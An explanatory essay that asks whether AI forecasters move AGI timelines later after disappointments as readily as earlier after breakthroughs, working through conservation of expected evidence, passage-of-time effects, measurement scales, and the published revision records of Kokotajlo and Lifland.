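# Do AI forecasters revise AGI timelines later after disappointments as readily as they revise them earlier after breakthroughs?

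## What does it mean to update asymmetrically on AI progress?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Researchers, company executives and experienced forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive, and many revise them publicly as new AI systems come out. These estimates generally moved sharply earlier between 2020 and early 2025, later during the rest of 2025, and earlier again in 2026.

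"Updating", a term from probability theory, means changing a belief in response to evidence. A forecaster updates asymmetrically by revising more for a surprise in one direction than for an equally informative surprise in the other. Critics often accuse AI forecasters of responding more to signs of fast progress than to signs of slow progress. They say an impressive new model brings forecast dates for AGI forward by years, while a disappointing one hardly changes them.

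### Timelines and their summaries

A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some other stated milestone, arrives. It usually includes some probability that the milestone never arrives. Hardly anyone quotes the whole distribution. In conversation, people give a single figure such as "two years" or "2030", and the listener has to guess what it describes.

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster named Nadia gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, 50% by the end of 2035 and 60% by the end of 2042. Her median date, by which she thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, is the end of 2035. Her remaining time, the gap between the date of the forecast and the median date, is ten years. The single year she finds most likely, or mode, might be 2030, even though she thinks AGI will probably not be here by then. Her distribution is lopsided because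 AGI could take many decades but cannot arrive before today, so the mode comes earlier than the median. Nadia could also state a probability by a fixed year, such as her 40% for 2032.

Real timelines have the same shape. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord works through one published distribution that peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of AGI arriving by then. Its median is 2030, and its middle 80% runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. The average arrival date is little help because, as *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, points out, it is undefined for anyone who gives some chance to AGI never arriving. The note's guess is that most people who name a number of years mean the median.

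Comparing a forecaster's most likely year with a median can suggest a revision that nobody made. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses humans in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. The group corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A reader of the group's blog made a similar mistake when asking why it expected AI to master coding only after reaching AGI. The group replied that the reader had compared a most likely year for AGI with a median for coding.

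A chart of the time remaining until AGI slopes downward even when no forecaster revises their median date, while a chart of median dates stays flat. For example, if Nadia holds her median at the end of 2035 throughout 2026, her remaining time falls from ten years to nine.

Fixed-year probabilities avoid that trouble, but each one covers only a single point on the timeline. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used them to report his change of mind in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell by twice as many percentage points as his probability for the start of 2033. Someone who saw only the 2033 probability would have thought that the events of 2025 had barely changed his forecast.

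### Until what, exactly?

Two forecasters can also disagree by decades because they are forecasting different things. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a survey in which AI researchers gave far later dates for AI automating "all occupations" than for AI doing "all tasks", although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. According to the review, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, defines AGI too strictly by requiring robotic skills that remote work does not need, and too loosely by leaving out long projects and new scientific insight.

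Other definitions set the bar elsewhere:

- The survey behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The question was when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 2050, on the assumption that it happens before 2100 at all.
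- AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts two milestones separately. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the group's stand-in for AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Some people are forecasting something other than a capability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several possibilities, including an effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*).

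Differing definitions affect revisions as well as disagreements, because a person's definition can shift between forecasts. The AI Futures Project's history of Daniel Kokotajlo's medians draws on statements about human-level machine intelligence, a "point of no return" and the automation of remote jobs. It is a fair reconstruction, but some of the movement in it may come from the wording. Vagueness also gets worse as the milestone gets nearer. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which looks distinct from the valley but has no clear edge when you enter it. By the time of his essay, an article in *Nature* had already argued that existing AI should count as AGI.

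### The evidence since 2020

In 2020 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks nobody had trained it for. Its main training, called pretraining, consisted of predicting the next word in a vast quantity of text. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in early 2023. In late 2024 OpenAI presented o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", which learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and work through a problem at length before answering. The evidence from 2025 was more mixed. Larger pretraining runs were yielding smaller gains. GPT-4.5, released in February, was much bigger than its predecessors but only modestly better, and GPT-5, released in August, was not a large advance either. According to an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, skill at mathematics and code had also not carried over to messier jobs such as booking a flight,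 and more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time, which is costly to extend.

Coding agents, programs that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision, then improved quickly around the turn of 2026. In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI released major new models for this work on the same day. By autumn there were signs that AI was speeding up AI research itself. The evaluation group METR examined this from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the basis for these figures, because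 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### One release, two surprises

An item in that chronology counts as a breakthrough, in the sense that matters for the charge, if it is evidence of more AI progress than the forecaster had expected, and as a disappointment if it is evidence of less. The items therefore can't be marked as good or bad news for early AGI without knowing what the forecaster expected. The size of the surprise is how improbable the evidence was under the expectations the forecaster had stated beforehand. Lifland and colleagues could quantify their surprise because they had forecasts from their model from less than three months before METR's report. Even in the most aggressive of these, the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from the report was under 4%.

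Forecasters may move their AGI timelines later even when progress speeds up, if it falls short of what they expected, as Greenblatt did in 2025. One of the main measures of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. That was roughly 50% faster than the long-run rate, but Greenblatt still moved later, having thought it quite plausible that models would be handling eight-hour tasks by August 2025. Someone who had expected the 210-day trend to continue could reasonably have moved earlier based on the same figures.

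Forecasters also disagree about how relevant a given result is to AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. But forecasters can have long timelines for reasons other than low expected scores. Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, trusts benchmarks less as a measure of progress towards it than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project does. A record score should therefore change Erdil's timeline less than Lifland's, and this difference is not a bias.

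### Three things "asymmetric" can mean

People who call AI forecasters asymmetric may mean that revisions towards earlier dates are more frequent, that they are larger, or that forecasters revise more in response to a surprise of the same size when it points to an earlier date. Only the third claim describes a bias by itself.

A forecaster who treats breakthroughs and disappointments alike can still move her timeline earlier more often than later. Suppose Nadia reviews her timeline every quarter for two years, and AI progress beats her expectations in six quarters and falls short in two. She moves earlier six times and later twice because the evidence was uneven. Her expectations may have been too low at the outset, but that would be a fault in her starting forecast and wouldn't show how she treats news. The real record has runs of this kind in both directions. *A visualization of changing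 AGI timelines*, another LessWrong post, reports that only one of the forecasters it follows moved earlier during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

A long run of revisions toward earlier dates can even come from responding too weakly to breakthroughs. A forecaster who revises by only half as much as the evidence warrants will have to make the other half of the revision later, and an observer will count two revisions instead of one. Mowshowitz makes roughly this complaint about the rush to shorter timelines in November 2026, much of which looked to him like people correcting an earlier failure to update.

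The size of revisions can also mislead, because a fair-minded forecaster will make large revisions after rare demonstrations and small ones in the other direction after the more common periods without them. Suppose Nadia gives a 20% chance that some company will demonstrate, within the next three months, an AI that completes month-long software projects unaided. If it happens, she will raise her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 from 50% to 58%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 48%. The upward revision is four times as large as the downward one but a quarter as likely, so the two balance out. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's probability must equal the probability-weighted average of the probabilities one expects to hold later.

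Measuring updates in years can also make equal changes in probability look unequal. If some piece of news raises all of Nadia's probabilities by ten points, her 40% for the end of 2032 becomes 50%, and her median moves three years earlier. If the news lowers them all by ten points, her 60% for the end of 2042 becomes 50%, and her median moves seven years later. On a chart of her medians, she would seem to overreact to disappointments, even though both changes were ten points, because her probability rises more slowly after her original median than before it.

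Updating asymmetrically can mean responding more per unit of surprise in one direction than in the other. Suppose Nadia is waiting for benchmark results due in December. She writes down a 10% chance of a score above 70 and a 10% chance of a score below 30, so either would surprise her equally. But a release on a Sunday might be just as unlikely and have no bearing on AGI. So she also writes down that a score above 70 is three times as likely if AGI is coming by the end of 2035 as if it is not, and that a score below 30 is three times as likely if it is not. Starting from 50%, those judgements commit her to 75% after the high score and 25% after the low one. If she would in fact go to 75% after the high score but only down to 45% after the low one, she is updating asymmetrically. Without the expectations she wrote down, the number and average size of her revisions would not be enough to establish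 this. Because the benchmark produces only one score, outsiders never see how she would have responded to the other, so they have to compare her responses across several events.

Under this definition, the bias can run in either direction. A sceptical Nadia who dropped to 25% after the low score and rose only to 55% after the high one would be just as asymmetric. Some people might fit that description. An 80,000 Hours episode describes a view, which it says is common among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a massive failure and showed that progress had more or less stopped. Its most generous explanation is that some of them tried AI some time ago, disliked it and never looked at the newer models. Researchers in the field have been too pessimistic as well. In 2022, the survey respondents in the 80,000 Hours review expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later,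 when AI could arguably do it already, they said 2025. That shows that their expectations were low, but not that they dismissed the evidence when it came. If both kinds of forecaster exist, their errors can cancel in a group's median, so the group can look even-handed when hardly anyone in it is.

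## How should an unbiased forecaster's dates move?

Conservation of expected evidence is the only restriction that probability theory puts on how an unbiased forecaster's probabilities change over time. Writing E for an average weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, the rule is:

E[later probability] = present probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, named the rule and derived it in a few lines in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Let H be the arrival of AGI by the end of 2030, and B a breakthrough during the next year. If AGI arrives by then, it does so either with the breakthrough or without it, so:

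P(H) = P(H and B) + P(H and not B)

P(H) = P(H given B) × P(B) + P(H given not B) × P(not B)

A year from now, a forecaster who reasons correctly will assign H a probability of P(H given B) if the breakthrough has happened and P(H given not B) if it hasn't. The right-hand side of the last line is therefore the average of her two possible later probabilities. The same argument applies to every later year. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

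### Rare breakthroughs and ordinary years

The average of the possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, must be zero, but any single revision can be large or small, in either direction. Suppose Omar, who is more sceptical than Nadia, gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. He thinks there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough next year that would raise this to 56%. Without one, he will go down to 16%. So he has a 10% chance of moving up by 36 points and a 90% chance of moving down by 4. Omar has no bias, because 0.1 × 36 equals 0.9 × 4 and the average revision is therefore zero.

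The moves differ so much in size because the breakthrough would be stronger evidence for Omar than a year without it. His numbers imply a 28% chance of the breakthrough that year if AGI is coming by 2030 and a 5.5% chance if it isn't, so seeing it would favour early AGI by about five to one. The chance of a year without it is 72% if AGI is coming by 2030 and 94.5% if it isn't, which favours later AGI by only 1.3 to one.

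Omar would be biased if he went to 56% after a breakthrough but stayed at 20% after a year without one. His later probability would then average 23.6%, which is 3.6 points above his current forecast. This is the simplest form of the charge against AI forecasters. The missing revision is only 4 points, so someone who publishes round numbers could leave it out without noticing, but the omissions would add up over several uneventful years.

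Yudkowsky's own example is more extreme. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that their accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt and a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. Someone who followed a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, but Spee could see the fault because he met many accused women and heard both.

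### The dispute over predictable revisions

In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, reported that forecasters of the war in Ukraine had cut the probability of Kyiv falling by April from 69% to 14% in two weeks, lowering it almost every day. If a share price did that, he wrote, investors would notice the trend and bet on a further fall, which would end the trend. He wondered whether forecasters were updating too cautiously or were too influenced by Ukrainian propaganda. A reader suggested that they might not be making a mistake, because the probability that a particular radioactive atom will decay by 1 April also falls every day until the atom decays, when it jumps to 100%.

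The comparison to shares fails because a trend can be likely to continue without being profitable to bet on. A trader who bets that Omar's probability will fall will probably gain 4 points but could lose 36. The bet earns nothing on average, so nobody has a reason to make it and the trend can continue.

A month later, Yudkowsky took a harsher view of such trends, this time in AI forecasts. The Metaculus forecast for a weak form of AGI had just shifted to a date about five years sooner, and it did so again in May. He complained of watching people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He thought a better reasoner would have jumped there years before, and that their beliefs would then have wandered at random. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a LessWrong post, criticised him for mocking Metaculus without publishing forecasts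 of his own. Several people argued with him in the comments, where he replied that the evidence behind the April shift hadn't changed his view at all. One sympathetic commenter suggested that he had drawn the same conclusion in 2016 from AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion.

Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky about the May shift, which followed DeepMind's announcement of Gato, a single system that could handle both language and games. He wrote that Gato only combined components that researchers had already published, so Metaculus should have moved sooner. David Johnston, one of the forecasters Yudkowsky was criticising, replied that his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine those skills in one system, as the question required, and that Gato resolved that doubt. Before the news, he expected the milestone in 2034, while the Metaculus community expected it in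 2042. Afterwards, he moved his date to 2026. The two men disagreed about how surprising Gato was, and they couldn't have determined who was right from a chart of the forecast.

Gregory Lewis answered the general claim in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023), arguing that conservation of expected evidence constrains only the average of one's future probabilities. A rational forecaster can therefore predict the direction of their next revision when a small move one way is likely and a large move the other way is possible but unlikely. Yudkowsky had made the same point in his 2007 essay, writing that a strong chance of weak evidence on one side must offset a weak chance of strong evidence on the other.

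Lewis argued that the effect extends well beyond the obvious case of questions with a deadline, such as whether a head of state will die before a given date. In January 2022 he might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should also think the next piece of news will probably be good for him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. These changes average out to zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. A forecaster above 50% should therefore usually expect small rises, and one below 50% should usually expect small falls.

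That defence fits Alexander's war forecasts better than it fits AGI. Someone who thinks AGI by 2030 is unlikely should expect that, in most cases, they will find it less and less likely over time. But between 2020 and early 2025, many forecasters who had given early AGI a low probability kept raising it. Lopsided expectations wouldn't usually produce a long run of increases from a low starting point, so the run needs another explanation, such as surprising evidence, starting probabilities that were too low, or slow updating.

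*Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes an exception that he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile down the river. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death is now 8%. There will probably be no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10%. The person can predict this increase with 80% confidence while thinking all along that death is unlikely. An AGI forecaster is in a similar position if she expects AI to pass some intermediate test soon but doubts that the last step to AGI will be quick. She can expect her probability of early AGI to rise when AI passes the test, provided she can't find out earlier how hard the last step is.

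### Is a steady trend evidence of anything?

A reader of Lewis's essay replied that a predictable trend is still some evidence of slow updating, though not proof. Careful forecasters sometimes produce such trends, but sluggish ones produce them more often. The reader guessed that the pattern on Metaculus was about twice as likely if its users were sluggish, but admitted making up the figure. If that figure were right, someone who had put the chance that Metaculus was sluggish at 30% should raise it to 46% after seeing the trend. This correction seems fair and is consistent with Lewis's argument, since he called such trends an unreliable sign of irrationality, not a worthless one.

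The weight to give the correction depends on how often forecasters update too slowly. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a LessWrong post, checked about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to see whether a rise in the forecast one day tended to be followed by another the next. Questions with many forecasters showed a slight tendency of this kind, which was gone after two days. But a test of day-to-day changes could not detect a person who takes four years to accept that AI is improving quickly.

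People overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, according to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), which studied a controlled experiment and betting and financial markets. If AGI forecasters do the same, they will push their dates back too far after each uneventful quarter and bring them forward too little after a breakthrough. That is the opposite of the bias they are accused of, though it can also produce a run of revisions towards earlier dates.

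A trend can also come from counting the same evidence several times. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, describes someone who hears one person after another announce a new belief without hearing their reasons. Each announcement is some evidence, but if all these people read the same paper, the listener will probably end up too confident. Someone who reads that six well-known researchers have shortened their timelines faces this problem. Yudkowsky's advice would be to jump ahead to where the trend is going, but someone who has been double-counting should reverse part of their update.

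Being ahead of the crowd also doesn't show that a forecaster was right to jump. Lewis imagines ten events, nine of which will happen. The crowd correctly gives each a 90% chance, while an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%. In nine cases the crowd will move towards 99% as evidence comes in, and the overconfident forecaster will seem to have foreseen the move. But that forecaster's Brier score, which measures error using squared differences, is 0.196, worse than the crowd's 0.180. AGI is a single event, so an overconfident forecaster could appear to have foresight for a long time.

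### How large an increase can a forecaster expect?

Carlsmith's essay was a response to people who became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4, including some who had expected AI to improve that much. Carlsmith points out that a forecaster should be at most 50% confident that one of their probabilities will later double, and at most 10% confident that it will rise tenfold. In general, the chance that a probability will be multiplied by x is at most 1 in x.

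The proof uses only the rule about averages. Suppose Omar, who is at 20%, were 60% sure that he would later be at 40% or higher. Even if he fell to 0% in every other case, his average later probability would be at least 0.6 × 40%, or 24%. Since that is more than 20%, his forecasts are inconsistent, and he should already have raised his probability.

The limit shows how surprising a past revision should have been. A forecaster who has gone from 10% to 50% on AGI by some fixed year should originally have given that increase at most a 20% chance of happening. Events with a 20% chance are not rare, so the increase alone is little reason to fault the forecaster. A hundred forecasters who made the same revision don't count as a hundred separate cases, because they were all watching the same AI systems. An increase from 1% to 50% should have had at most a 2% chance, and the most likely explanation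 for it is that 1% was never a reasonable figure.

No equivalent limit applies to most decreases. Omar gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, so he must be 80% sure that this probability will end up at zero. But a fall in one probability is a rise in its opposite, so the limit does apply to someone who is nearly certain. A person who is 99.99% sure of AGI by 2050 gives the alternative 0.01%. Dropping to 99% would mean raising the alternative a hundredfold, to 1%, so they should see at most a 1% chance of ever doing so.

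### A year without AGI

A forecast can change without any news, just because time passes. Pruss (2023), in *Predictability of future credence changes*, explains this with a puzzle by the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable technician will come after 8 am and no later than 4 pm, and is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. You can be certain the evening before that there will be a moment shortly after eight when the technician has not come yet. By then some of the morning has passed and none of the afternoon, so the afternoon has become more likely. The same applies to AGI, because each day without it rules out an early date and leaves all the later ones.

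Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived yet, and her median is ten years away. The yearly chance must be about 6.7%, which compounds to 50% over ten years. If a year passes without AGI and with no other news, her median is still ten years away, so it has moved one calendar year later. Her probability of AGI by the original date has fallen from 50% to about 46%, because only nine years remain. The calculation is 1 − 0.5^(9/10), using a formula from *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves*, an essay on how forecasts should change between pieces of news.

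If she had instead spread her probability evenly over the next twenty years, her median would also have been ten years away. After a year without AGI, nineteen years would remain and their midpoint would be nine and a half years away, so her median date would move only half a year later. The size of the passage-of-time shift depends on how much probability she had placed on the year that just ended. She removes that probability, then moves her median later until it has passed half that amount. This takes more years where her probability is thinly spread. The table gives four cases, all starting with a median ten years away.

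| How the forecaster spreads her probability | Chance of AGI in the first year | Shift in the median after a year without AGI | New chance of AGI by the original date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance starts near zero and grows steadily | 0.7% | 18 days later | 49.7% |
| Even spread over 20 years | 5% | 6 months later | 47.4% |
| Same chance every year | 6.7% | 1 year later | 46.4% |
| Yearly chance starts high and falls with the square root of time | 19.7% | 7.3 years later | 37.7% |

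A forecaster who keeps the same calendar date as time passes can therefore be shifting towards faster AI progress without saying so. At the start of 2026, Nadia's median was the end of 2035, and she gave a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2042. Suppose that she put 4% of her probability on 2026 and spread the ten percentage points between the end of 2035 and the end of 2042 evenly. If 2026 passes without AGI or other news, her median should move to the spring of 2037, when her original forecast reached 52%. If she instead keeps her median at the end of 2035, a chart of her dates will be flat, but her median will be well over a year earlier than her original forecast implies.

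A forecaster can hold a date steady without implicitly shortening her timeline. If she thinks AGI requires several more years of work, she gives almost no probability to the coming year, as in the top row of the table. When that year passes and the work is on schedule, she has no reason to change her date. If the work falls behind, she should move her date later because of the delay, but the passing of the year itself justifies very little further change.

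The shift towards later dates is also compatible with conservation of expected evidence. For the forecaster with a constant yearly chance, the average arrival date is about 14.4 years away. There is a 93% chance that the coming year will move that date one year later, and a 7% chance that AGI will arrive during the year, about 14 years earlier than she expected. These two possibilities cancel out. But people will compare AGI forecasts only if AGI hasn't arrived, so they will see only the moves towards later dates. If forecasters with a roughly constant yearly chance learned nothing about AI for five years, their median dates should therefore move about five years later. If the dates didn't move, that would be evidence of a bias towards early dates.

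Lewis suggests that an unbiased forecaster's average date tends to move earlier. Forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, so the average date is well after the most likely one. As evidence comes in, a forecaster will usually find that things are going roughly as she thought most likely, so her average will creep earlier, with an occasional large jump later if something goes badly wrong. This can happen when forecasters learn a lot each year about the route to AGI, but not when they learn only that AGI hasn't arrived. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, the most likely date is always the present, but each year without AGI moves the average date later. Real forecasters are subject to both effects, and which is stronger depends on how much they learned that year.

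### Years, ratios or odds

Even after allowing for the calendar, it isn't obvious how to measure a revision. Suppose two forecasters read the same report at the end of 2026 and both move their medians earlier. Priya's goes from the end of 2030 to the end of 2028, and Omar's goes from the end of 2056 to the end of 2046. They also publish their probabilities for two fixed years. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 75% is odds of three to one.

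| Measure | Priya's revision | Omar's revision | Larger revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 2 years earlier | 10 years earlier | Omar |
| Remaining time | 4 years to 2, a cut of a half | 30 years to 20, a cut of a third | Priya |
| Odds of AGI by the end of 2028 | 25% to 50%, odds tripled | 3% to 4%, odds up by about a third | Priya |
| Odds of AGI by the end of 2040 | 80% to 83%, odds up by about a fifth | 25% to 38%, odds up by more than four-fifths | Omar |

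Calendar years are the easiest to understand, and they are what matters to someone planning around a date. They work well for comparing two revisions that one forecaster makes close together in time, once the passage-of-time shift is removed, but badly for comparing Priya with Omar, because she could not have moved her date ten years earlier.

Measuring remaining time by ratios, or equivalently on a logarithmic scale, solves that problem. It suits forecasters who mainly disagree about how fast AI is improving. If progress turns out to be twice as fast as each assumed, everyone's remaining time halves, whether it was four years or forty. The scale also works for a forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance, since a year without news leaves their remaining time unchanged and so counts as no revision. It is misleading very close to the milestone, where going from six months to three counts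 as much as going from forty years to twenty.

The odds a forecaster gives to AGI by a fixed year are the best measure for testing the charge of asymmetric updating, because changes in them correspond directly to the strength of the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a result are the odds before it multiplied by how much likelier the result is if AGI is coming by that year than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so evidence of three to one in favour and evidence of three to one against move the log-odds by the same amount in opposite directions. From 50% they lead to 75% and 25%. From 10% they lead to 25% and about 3.6%, a rise of 15 points and a fall of 6, which looks like favouritism towards good news even though the two changes are equal in log-odds. The year has to be one that the forecaster is really unsure about, however, since Priya's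 odds for 2040 hardly change when she changes her mind.

An unbiased forecaster's revisions should average out to zero in probabilities but not in log-odds, as a commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proved. In Omar's example, the breakthrough would raise his log-odds by 1.63 and a year without it would lower them by 0.27. Weighted by their chances of 10% and 90%, these revisions average −0.08, although he has no bias. Anyone who averaged many such revisions in log-odds would wrongly conclude that forecasters like Omar lean towards disappointment. Percentage points are therefore the right unit for checking whether revisions average out to zero, while log-odds are right for comparing the responses to two particular surprises.

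If a forecaster publishes only median dates, it is hard to judge on any scale whether they move too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built statistical tests for whether a series of probabilities has moved too much. The tests work because probabilities have a fixed range, so someone who starts at 5% and reasons correctly can reach 100% only 5% of the time. They proved that no similar test is possible for a series of expected values, such as expected inflation, when the spread around them is unknown. An estimate that keeps swinging between 0.01 and 0.99 is very suspicious if the true answer must be 0 or 1, but unremarkable if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. AGI dates have the same problem. A forecaster whose median jumps by five years and then back may be overreacting to the news, or may have had a middle 80% that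 ran from 2027 to beyond 2050 all along.

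## What do the AI 2027 authors' published revisions show?

Few forecasters have left a record long enough to test whether they revise their timelines later as readily as earlier, but Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have. In January 2026 Lifland went through old posts, tweets and survey answers and listed the median AGI forecasts the two had given. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the list with the reasons for each change, where Lifland could find or remember them. Both men have revised their forecasts three times since, in April, August and November 2026.

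### The two records

When Lifland knew only the year of a median, he plotted it at the middle of that year. The remaining times in these tables follow the same rule.

**Kokotajlo**

| Forecast made | Median date for AGI | Years remaining | Change in median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 | | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | 20 years earlier | None listed |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 9.6 | 20 years earlier | None listed |
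| August 2021 | 2029 | 7.9 | 1 year earlier | None listed |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.6 | 2 years earlier | None listed |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | None | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 | 1 year later | Colleagues' argument; pretraining slowdown |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 | 1.5 years later | Talk with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | "Around 2030" | 4.6 | 0.5 years later | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
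| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | 0.5 years later | New forecasting model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3.2 | 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | 2.3 | 7 months earlier | New forecasting methods |

**Lifland**

| Forecast made | Median date for AGI | Years remaining | Change in median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | 39 | | |
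| July 2022 | 2050 | 28 | 10 years earlier | Benchmark scores beat his forecasts |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 14 | 12 years earlier | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and another forecaster's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 11 | 3 years earlier | Forgotten; partly the company he kept |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 7.5 | 3 years earlier | Early versions of his model; benchmark scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 6.2 | 1 year earlier | Finished model |
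| July 2025 | 2033 | 8.0 | 2 years later | Corrections to the model; study of programmers |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 9.6 | 2 years later | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | 9.0 | 0.5 years earlier | Finished new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | 7.2 | 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding agents |

The exact months are not very reliable. The April 2026 rows are calculated from the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported in both men's medians for TED-AI, its stand-in for AGI. Kokotajlo's August figure comes from a reader who looked it up on the group's forecasting website and quoted it in a comment on its blog. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that replaces top researchers was a month later than his TED-AI median, although that AI should come first.

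In November the group gave a range of 35–65% for the chance of TED-AI before 2028, instead of individual medians. Both men's forecasts had moved earlier.

### How far they moved

Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier four times before 2025, then later three or four times by January 2026, then earlier three times. The number of later moves is uncertain because "end of 2029" in August 2025 and "around 2030" in November may have been the same forecast. If so, plotting the second at the middle of 2030 creates a half-year revision that he never made. Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times up to April 2025, then later twice, and has moved it only earlier in 2026. His half-year revision in January 2026 also looks like an effect of rounding.

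Since late 2020, Kokotajlo has moved his median date for AGI by similar amounts in both directions. He moved it three years earlier between November 2020 and December 2022, and about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026. In January 2026, his old median would have been a year and a half away, while his new one was nearly five years away. If he gave AGI the same chance every year, a year passing without AGI could explain about one year of that shift, but not the other two and a half.

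The comparison gives much the same result in proportional terms. In August 2025 Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of the time remaining by about half, from 2.9 years to 4.4, and in April 2026 he shortened it by about a third, from 4.7 years to 3.2. As ratios, the two revisions nearly cancel out, which could not have happened if he had ignored disappointments.

Between 2018 and 2020, Kokotajlo's median moved forty years earlier in two steps, far more than any later change. Critics could reasonably cite this as the kind of lurch they have in mind, but it is also the least reliable part of the record, because Kokotajlo didn't give a median in 2018 or early 2020. He put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 30% and then at 40%, and Lifland guessed that these meant medians of around 2070 and 2050. If Kokotajlo had thought the chance was the same every year, his medians would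 have been about 2060 and 2047, and the first step would have been thirteen years instead of twenty. Going from 30% to 40% raises the odds by a little over half.

The second step also includes a change in what was being forecast, since the November 2020 figure was for the "point of no return", which could easily come before AGI. Kokotajlo's forecast certainly moved much earlier during 2020, the year of GPT-3, but part of the twenty-year shift may come from this change.

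Lifland has forgotten exactly why he shortened his timeline by twelve years between July 2022 and January 2024, though he thinks faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4, was probably part of it. He did record his reason for the previous move, from 2060 to 2050, at the time. He and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. That was a response to a breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it shortened his timeline by only ten years, and he didn't record a median in the 2030s until a year and a half later.

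In both records, the largest revisions toward earlier dates have the poorest explanations. The revisions toward later dates are recent and well documented, so they are easier to examine and criticize.

### Two years at 2027

Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4 and presented its first reasoning models in that time, and judging by his median, he seems not to have reacted to either.

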